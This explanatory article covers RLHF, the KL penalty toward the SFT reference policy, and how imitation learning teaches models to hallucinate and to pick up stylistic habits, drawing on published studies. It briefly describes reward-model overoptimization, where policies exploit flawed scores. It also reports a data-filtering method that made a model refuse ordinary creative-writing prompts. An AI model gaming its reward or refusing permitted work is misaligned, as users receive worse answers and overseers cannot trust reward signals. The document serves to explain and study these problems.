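# How a KL penalty can preserve the flaws of a supervised fine-tuned language model

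## Imitation, reward and the KL penalty in language model training

A KL penalty is a term in the objective for training a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's reward in proportion to how far its responses differ from those of a fixed earlier model, usually one trained to imitate example answers. Developers want the model to stay close to the earlier one because that model already writes fluent, relevant answers. But imitation also produces faults, such as confident claims about things the model does not know and stock phrases copied from the examples, and correcting these faults also raises the penalty.

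### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, produced the right name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

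Those later stages follow the template of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method was later used for ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to imitate. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusted the model's weights to make each token of a demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The result is the SFT model. SFT works the same way as pretraining, but on different text. The model generates no text of its own during this stage, and the data don't include judgments about which responses are better.

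Comparisons supply that judgment. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and most of those responses came from SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a single score r(x, y). For each pair of responses in a ranking, training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

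where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores is therefore a prediction, namely the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response to the second. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3.5 means 97%.

The last stage, reward optimization, no longer involves the human writers. The model samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 such episodes, using about 31,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

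### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To penalize drift, developers need a number for it. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference policy, the frozen model from which drift counts. For one prompt x,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

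Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, a direct answer and "I don't know". The reference policy gives the direct answer with probability 0.9 and "I don't know" with probability 0.1. If training swaps these probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) = −0.22 + 1.98 = 1.76 nats. The divergence is 0.51 nats if training makes the two responses equally likely, and zero if it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

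The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the even split, KL(π ‖ ρ) is 0.51 nats and KL(ρ ‖ π) is 0.37. RLHF normally uses KL(π ‖ ρ), which averages over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is largest when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce.

The objective of reward optimization is then

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

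averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is a price: the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference, and they give the optimum in closed form, as the reference distribution reweighted toward high-reward responses. A price is not a limit, though. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

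No computer can sum over every possible response. As Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain, implementations estimate the divergence from responses that the policy samples, and they do it one token at a time. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio π/ρ is a sum with one term per token. The charge at each token is

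β · [ ln π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) − ln ρ(token | prompt and earlier tokens) ]

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward model gives one score at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to every token.

In the two-response example with the reversed odds, suppose the responses differ from their first token, and both models assign the same probabilities to every token after that. When the policy produces "I don't know", the token "I" receives a penalty of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 nats, times β, and the remaining tokens receive none. When the policy produces the direct answer, the first token's penalty is −2.20 nats times β, which increases the reward. The policy produces "I don't know" nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 · 2.20 − 0.1 · 2.20, the same 1.76 nats as before. The penalty for a change in behavior can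 thus fall almost entirely on the one token where the two models' probabilities differ.

Implementations differ in where they put this estimate. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward, whereas some newer algorithms add it directly to the loss function. Shah and colleagues compared four configurations and showed that only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the divergence. The same β may therefore constrain the model more strongly in one codebase than in another.

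### Why developers penalize drift

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, which in InstructGPT's case were mostly between responses of SFT models. Its scores predict labelers' preferences fairly well for similar text. For text unlike anything in the comparisons, its scores are extrapolations, and some are badly wrong. Optimization pushes the language model toward responses whose scores are mistakenly high, because a high score is rewarded whether or not it is accurate.

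In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and varied β to get policies at different distances from the SFT model. Labelers then compared the results with summaries that people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The over-optimized policy produced summaries that the reward model scored highly, such as one of a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. It opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and, like most of the other samples from that policy, ends with swearing and a "pls".

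Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more cleanly by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, optimized policies against the smaller models, and found that the large model's score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At any given KL divergence from that starting point, runs with a penalty scored no better on the large model than runs without one. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does little to improve the direction in which it moves.

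The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, even a perfect reward would be a problem, since the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for another purpose when they trained models to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Their labelers judged only the style, so they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy thus determined by default whatever the labelers did not grade, which is useful when its defaults are good.

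Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with a range of β values and had labelers rate the responses on a seven-point scale. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. The main models used 0.02. In the two-response prompt, the penalty for reversing the odds at β = 0.02 is 0.035 units of reward, a score difference at which labelers would choose the higher-scoring response only 51% of the time. At β = 2 the penalty is 3.5 units, which corresponds to a 97% preference, so the policy will make few changes, good or bad.

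The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so the sweep's value of 0.02 can't be assumed to suit other systems. The runs also mixed in updates on pretraining text, which restrained the policy somewhat even at β = 0. Because the labelers rated overall quality, the setting with the best average response could still leave a particular fault of the SFT model entirely or almost entirely uncorrected, and the ratings would not show it.

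According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty against a reference policy, although many recipes for training reasoning models and agents now omit it.

### The reference policy and the initialization

The SFT model usually has two easily confused roles in reward optimization. It is the initialization, whose weights training starts from, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy, which the KL penalty compares with the policy being trained at every step. Ouyang and colleagues used one SFT checkpoint for both roles, and most later work does the same.

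The mathematics does not require the reference policy to be the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-3 instead in a side experiment, trying to recover scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks that RLHF had lowered. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times their default, but did not fully succeed. Lambert notes that the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts standard RLHF with PPO in its original form, where the reference is typically the policy from the previous update. Because that reference moves with the policy, it limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

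The reference and the initialization can each preserve a fault, in different ways. The KL penalty toward the reference may outweigh the reward gained by removing the fault. The initial weights may produce the fault almost every time, so that the policy rarely samples the better behavior and is rarely rewarded for it. The fault may also survive because the reward model does not give it a lower score. When one checkpoint is both reference and initialization, the finished model alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

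The KL divergence is computed only from the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses, so it does not measure whether a change from the reference policy is an improvement. Descriptions of the reference policy tend to emphasize its merits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fluency, instruction following and a sense of which responses are reasonable, and Lambert gives the intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. Both are fair descriptions of a good SFT model, but the penalty also applies to changes that correct the model's faults. In the earlier example with two responses, a policy that switches from the direct answer to "I don't know" loses something useful if the direct answer is correct, but repairs a fault if it is invented. The divergence is 1.76 nats in both cases, so the penalty is the same. Only the reward can distinguish them,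 so whether an inherited fault survives depends on whether the reward model scores the repair high enough above the fault to outweigh the penalty.

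## How imitation teaches a model to assert what it does not know

People who write demonstrations use facts they remember or look up, some of which the model may not have learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce their text anyway, and nothing in the text marks which facts the model already learned. As a result, an SFT model can give a direct answer nine times in ten whether or not it has learned the fact.

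### The argument from mismatched knowledge

Suppose the writer of a demonstration looks up a little-known chemist's birthplace and states it. The pretraining data contained nothing about the chemist, but the model can use the surname and the period to narrow the birthplace to twenty equally plausible towns. At the token where the town's name begins, the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right town. If the model spreads all the probability evenly over the twenty towns, the loss is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If it reserves half for "I don't know", the loss is ln 40, or 3.7 nats, because the writer did not write "I don't know". The model therefore lowers its loss by guessing, and by writing the rest of the sentence in the tone of someone who has checked.

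The general form needs one more symbol. Let h stand for whatever the writer knows and the model does not. The writer's text follows P(y | x, h), but the model sees only the prompt x, and the distribution that minimizes its expected loss is an average over what it cannot see:

P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. Sampling from this average amounts to drawing one value of h at random, weighted by how plausible the model finds it, and then writing as a person would who had actually observed that value. The probabilities can be perfectly accurate. A town that gets 5% may be right 5% of the time. But the reader sees one sampled sentence, and the sentence doesn't reveal that a draw took place.

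Having writers sometimes admit ignorance helps only a little, because the model learns to abstain as often as they did, on the kinds of question that they could not answer. If they declined 2% of questions and nothing in the wording predicts which ones, the model declines about 2%, even if it lacks the answers to 40%. More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix this, because they bring the model closer to the writers' average behavior, which is the source of the problem.

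John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to the news site The Decoder, he pictured the pretrained network as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Training on "What is the genre of Star Wars?" teaches the function to output something the graph contains. But if the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the function to output an answer that the graph doesn't contain.

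The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg then set out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that the model must answer from memory, since summarizing a supplied text or making up a story doesn't depend on facts the model may not know. When the model lacks an answer, he says, fine-tuning can make it memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or the model can generalize from the example, in which case all it can learn is to make something up. The people who assemble the data can't simply leave such questions out, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg and Schulman both concluded that training also had to score the model's own answers.

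Imitation can also teach a model to withhold what it knows, if the writer says "I don't know" where the model has the answer. This is usually less dangerous than inventing facts, though it makes the model look less capable than it is. One model can have both faults in different subjects. Goldberg expected both in the many open models that developers were then fine-tuning on the outputs of OpenAI's models. They would invent facts where OpenAI's model knew more than they did, and decline to answer where it knew less.

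### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

To test this, researchers need to establish what a model knows before they fine-tune it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, counted a fact as known if the pretrained model could produce it when prompted. Their questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, using ten prompts with different sets of four worked examples and collecting the most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. A fact was Unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. The others were HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, depending on whether the most probable answer was right for all, some or none of the prompts.

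The classification held up reasonably well. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers. The sets were equal in size but differed in the share of Unknown facts, and the test questions concerned people, places and works that did not appear in training. A larger Unknown share lowered test accuracy, and the loss grew with longer training, to as much as 14 percentage points. A simple regression fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

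accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known share learned) − 8.3 · (unknown share learned)

Each share is the number of training examples of that type that the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Most of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had known before fine-tuning. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best checkpoint to 55.8% by the end of training.

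Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven types of question that the training data omitted, so learning where unfamiliar places are could lead the model to make errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew.

Readers who commented on Goldberg's essay raised an objection that this experiment can address. In Schulman's picture, training changes only a small function on top of a fixed graph of facts. But developers often update every weight in the network. Training on "Solo" should then add the missing fact to the graph, as pretraining would have done, and the model would learn the answer rather than learn to guess.

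Gekhman and colleagues updated every weight, and their results partly support the objection that full fine-tuning can teach the missing facts. After 50 passes through the data, the model had learned all the new facts, but it learned them much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. One likely reason for the difference in speed is that known examples all exercise the same skill, retrieving what is already stored, whereas each new fact has to be stored separately. A habit of guessing is also a shared skill, so the model should learn it early. As the model learned the new facts, it also made more errors on old ones.

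The slow learning also complicates the argument. At that early checkpoint, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. Most SFT runs are short, so many may stop before the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured occurs.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the habit itself, though. Every example in these sets, known or unknown, was a question followed by an answer, so every model learned to answer everything. In another experiment, they replaced the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At its best checkpoint, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabeled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22, and right answers fell from 43 to 36. With the relabeled set,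 training for longer also no longer lowered the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

### Guessing or forgetting

Some of the same researchers later doubted that a learned habit explains the errors on old facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first reproduced the effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts left out of training rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop when the training set contained only known facts.

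They then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely, but learning a million spliced names lowered its score on real places by up to 39 points, while learning the identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so they should have done equal harm if fine-tuning simply taught it to answer without knowledge. Names that combined spliced words and random identifiers had effects in between. With 10,000 new facts, the drop grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names more closely resembled real cities in the model's internal representations.

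Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar representations. In their mathematical account, a training step that ties Bergadena to Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between its representations of the two names. A random identifier's representation overlaps with hardly any others, so learning a fact about one should cause little interference.

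This is good evidence about why a model loses facts it once had, and it weakens the earlier interpretation of Gekhman and colleagues' main result. It bears much less on the argument from mismatched knowledge, which concerns questions the model could never answer. None of the training data in this experiment showed a model declining to answer, so a habit of guessing could only have appeared as errors on old facts. Random identifiers are also so unlike real names that a guessing habit learned on them might not carry over to questions about Milan. Forgetting and guessing are probably separate faults that the same demonstrations can cause.

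Kaplan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty during fine-tuning itself as a remedy. They froze a copy of the model after one pass over known facts only, and penalized later divergence from it. The model's score on old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it still learned nearly all the new ones. The penalty helped here because it kept the model close to a copy made before the unknown facts entered the data.

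### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

Experiments that change what a model learns to say when it lacks the answer make its habit of guessing easier to see. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observe that when a model can't work out the individual answers to its unfamiliar training examples, it can still reduce the loss by finding the one distribution of responses that best fits all of them. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, it is the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. They hypothesize that the model falls back on that mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

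The first test used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the other, this was true only of familiar questions, and the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both fine-tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Since the training sets differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, those answers must have caused the difference in the models' guesses.

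The second test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labeling the training data:

- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
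- With the same number of "I don't know" labels scattered without regard to familiarity, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

The first of these is ordinary SFT, in which the demonstrator knows answers that the model may not. The third is close to imitating a writer whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. It teaches the model to decline some questions it could answer and guess at others it can't. Only the second set teaches the model to abstain on roughly the right questions, and building it required first measuring what the model knows.

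These experiments used one fairly small model and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, so the objection about full fine-tuning has some force here. The relabeling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues answers that objection, because they trained all the weights and "I don't know" labels had a similar effect.

### Keeping demonstrations within the model's knowledge

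A paragraph written by a chat model can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FLAME* using biographies. They scored each one with FActScore, an automated method that splits a text into single claims and computes the share that Wikipedia supports.

In a pilot study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 biographies from one of two sources. The model had written one set unaided, scoring 39.1, and the other with the help of a search system, scoring 55.4. Fine-tuning on the search-assisted biographies gave a lower score (35.7) than fine-tuning on the unaided ones (37.9). The gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is small, but it is in the direction the mismatch argument predicts and the opposite of what one would expect from the quality of the data.

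The larger experiment used Llama 2 70B and about 3,200 human-written demonstrations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Prompted with five examples, the pretrained model scored 53.1 on biographies, with an average of 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 false ones. After fine-tuning on the human demonstrations, it scored 44.7, with 21.1 correct and 26.8 false. Fine-tuning made the biographies longer, and about 70% of the net increase in claims was false.

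FLAME keeps the human response when a prompt needs no facts and otherwise uses responses that the pretrained model wrote. The resulting model scored 49.5, with 19.9 correct claims and 19.5 false ones. A GPT-4 judge preferred it to the standard SFT model 51.2% of the time on general instructions, so the change didn't appear to harm its helpfulness.

A model's own writing is only a rough guide to what it knows, since the model also makes things up. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared FLAME with stricter methods under the name knowledge-aligned SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 Open Assistant demonstrations and changed only the responses.

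Their main method, Recall Rewrite, checks each human-written response claim by claim. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. It then writes five questions about each remaining claim. The pretrained Qwen model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

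About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims passed, and 302 responses became refusals. Whether a claim was true did not affect the decision. For example, one demonstration correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but the rewrite dropped the figure because all ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined.

The test sometimes wrongly rejects a claim. For example, it rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers had the year right, but the claim failed because the questions also asked for the city and three answers named the wrong one. Nearly 5% of the rejected claims had support from at least six of the ten answers.

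Becker and colleagues also tested UNIT-cut, a method from Wu and colleagues that removes claims to which the pretrained model assigns a low probability in context. Another variant, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own responses, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The table gives the results for biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

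| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

FLAME did not help here, unlike in Lin and colleagues' own experiments. The difference may come from model size. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes up more of what it writes than a 70-billion-parameter one, so its own responses are worse training data. The better result for Evidence Rewrite fits that explanation. UNIT-cut seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, since it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

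Recall Rewrite removed far more unsupported claims, but largely because the model refused to write half of the biographies, and the total number of supported claims roughly halved. The biographies it did write had about 10 supported claims each, the same as after standard SFT, and about 8 unsupported ones instead of 18. However, these averages cover different sets of people. Becker and colleagues report that the refusals were almost entirely for people about whom the standard model had made things up, which leaves better-known subjects among the rest.

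Both the removal of unknown claims and the 302 refusals in the training data seem to contribute to this result. With only 100 refusals in training, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims had support. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the training data at 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses, and varied how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in those other responses were known. When all were known, the model refused 214 biographies and 51.8% of its claims had support. When half were known it refused 13, and when none were it refused 4, with about 39% of its claims supported in both cases.

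The same number of example refusals had almost no effect unless the other demonstrations stayed within what the model knew. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, because if the answered examples are also full of unfamiliar claims, unfamiliarity no longer signals that the model should refuse. However, the responses also got somewhat shorter as the known share fell, and the experiment covers only one model and dataset. The main comparison held on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, where Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 37.3% to 47.3% and refusals from 3 to 120.

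A strict filter has drawbacks even when it works as intended. Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for MaybeKnown facts, apparently because the model needs practice at retrieving facts it knows less firmly. Recall Rewrite also refused too often. On a benchmark that mixes real and invented concepts, it refused 66% of the questions it should have refused, up from 44%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing that required no factual knowledge.

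## How imitation teaches habits of style

The same opening phrase or bulleted-list format can appear in thousands of demonstrations, while a fact about a little-known chemist may appear in only one. The SFT loss gives no extra weight to the tokens that carry information, so a phrase that recurs throughout the data affects training far more than any one fact.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 demonstrations begin with "Here are", and the pretrained model gives that opening a probability of 1% whatever the prompt. If we treat all other openings as one alternative, raising the probability to 60% cuts the average loss at the opening from 2.77 nats to 0.67. Over the whole training set, this reduces the total loss by about 21,000 nats, compared with 3 nats for learning the chemist's birthplace. The model also learns the opening quickly, because thousands of examples require the same adjustment. Since the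 adjustment doesn't depend on the prompt, it carries over to prompts unlike any in the training data.

The model learns other habits the same way. It learns length through the probability of the token that ends a response, and layout through the probabilities of line breaks, asterisks and numerals. It learns to favor certain words, including hedges such as "may" or "however", by giving them a slightly higher probability in many contexts.

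Perfect imitation would reproduce each habit as often as the demonstrators did, and on the same kinds of prompt. In practice, a model can learn how often the demonstrators used lists before it learns when they used them, and so put lists where none of them would have. Text generation can exaggerate a habit further. If the system always picks the most probable token, an opening with a probability of 60% appears every time.

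### Early comparisons of style and substance

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares a tuned chat model with its pretrained version one token at a time. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, taking its most probable token at each step. At every position, the researchers gave the pretrained model the same prompt and preceding text, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The pretrained model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

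The tokens outside the pretrained model's top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. The two models mostly agreed on factual tokens. In a reply about the Chihuahua, for example, the pretrained model also ranked the breed's name first, and it could write the answer fluently when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two models tuned by imitation alone, differed from their pretrained versions in much the same way.

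The method understates how differently the two models would write on their own, because the pretrained model always saw what the chat model had already written. After a polite opening and the first item of a list, almost any model would continue in the same style. The method also counts a token as unchanged when its probability rises from 40% to 99%. Still, the result suggests that a few early choices set much of the style. The same researchers also got the pretrained model to write like an assistant without further training, by putting three example answers and some general instructions before the question. If three examples are enough to produce this style, training on thousands of demonstrations should easily make it permanent.

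In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how style and accuracy change as the amount of imitation data grows. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had posted online. The last column of the table compares two separate ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity to ChatGPT.

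| Resemblance to ChatGPT's reply | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

However, the models became less accurate on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers nonetheless rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. One of its replies, on two reinforcement learning algorithms, had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

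Imitation did teach the models some substance when the demonstrations kept to one task. Fine-tuning on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27. Examples in broad conversational data share little except their style, which is probably why the models learned style from them.

Both studies are now history, and neither followed a single model from one training stage to the next.

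### When a habit is a flaw

Users want many of the habits that chat models have. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT also picked up its avoidance of toxic language. Other habits help only in some contexts. A numbered list suits a recipe but would look strange in a letter of condolence, and hedging is a nuisance unless the answer is uncertain.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines when the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" is warranted. The construction was 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense in the output of five commercial models as in a collection of human texts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 307 of the models' uses, and the labels were then audited. A use counted as substantive if the context gave some reason to consider X and rejecting X added information. It was optional if it was correct but unneeded, and defective if, for example,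 it denied something true.

Of the models' uses of the contrast, 52.8% were optional and 1.3% were defective. Of 33 human uses, a small sample, 33.3% were optional. In one substantive use, a swimmer who has struggled with injuries gives a victory speech and recalls the mornings of training instead of the moment of touching the wall. The contrast makes sense because a winner would naturally think of the finish. In an optional use, a commentator says that the importance of Lionel Messi's World Cup title is not that he finally won, although nobody had suggested that was all it meant.

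By this standard, a habit becomes a flaw when the model uses it whether or not the context calls for it. Counting words can't detect this, and banning the construction would remove the good uses along with the bad.

A model's mannerisms can also be hard to separate from its competence. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares how pretrained and tuned models continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the pretrained models'. Different prompt formats explain part of this gap, but with identical prompts, the rates for three tuned models were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than for their pretrained versions.

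The researchers then computed the average difference between the two models' internal activations and removed that component while the tuned model was writing. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, Pangram's detection rate fell from 100% to 2%. Across a sample from five models, the resulting text was plainer and still much more relevant than the pretrained models' text, but an AI judge scored it about three quarters of a point below the ordinary tuned output for both fluency and relevance. One essay by a Llama model became ungrammatical as well as less polished. Some of the features that mark text as machine-written therefore also make it better.

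### Changes from stage to stage

A few open model families, such as Tülu and OLMo, come with a checkpoint from each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage a habit appears. After SFT, these models go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

Peng and colleagues measured how often the construction they studied appeared in 12 checkpoints from five open model families. It became more frequent between pretraining and SFT in all five families, and again after DPO in both families that had a DPO checkpoint. But in ten of the 12 checkpoints, its rate was less than half the lowest rate in commercial models, and also below the rate in the human texts. SFT made the construction more common in these models, but not excessive. The heavy overuse was in the commercial models, whose training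 data and intermediate checkpoints are not public.

Word choice changes more sharply at SFT. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree" and found that they often gave the same few answers. When asked to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then gave the same requests to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B. The share of its answers that matched the most common one across all the models rose from 23% after pretraining to 54% after SFT. It then changed little, to 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. "Serendipity" did not appear in 199 answers from the pretrained checkpoint. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training cut it to 7% and then 2%.

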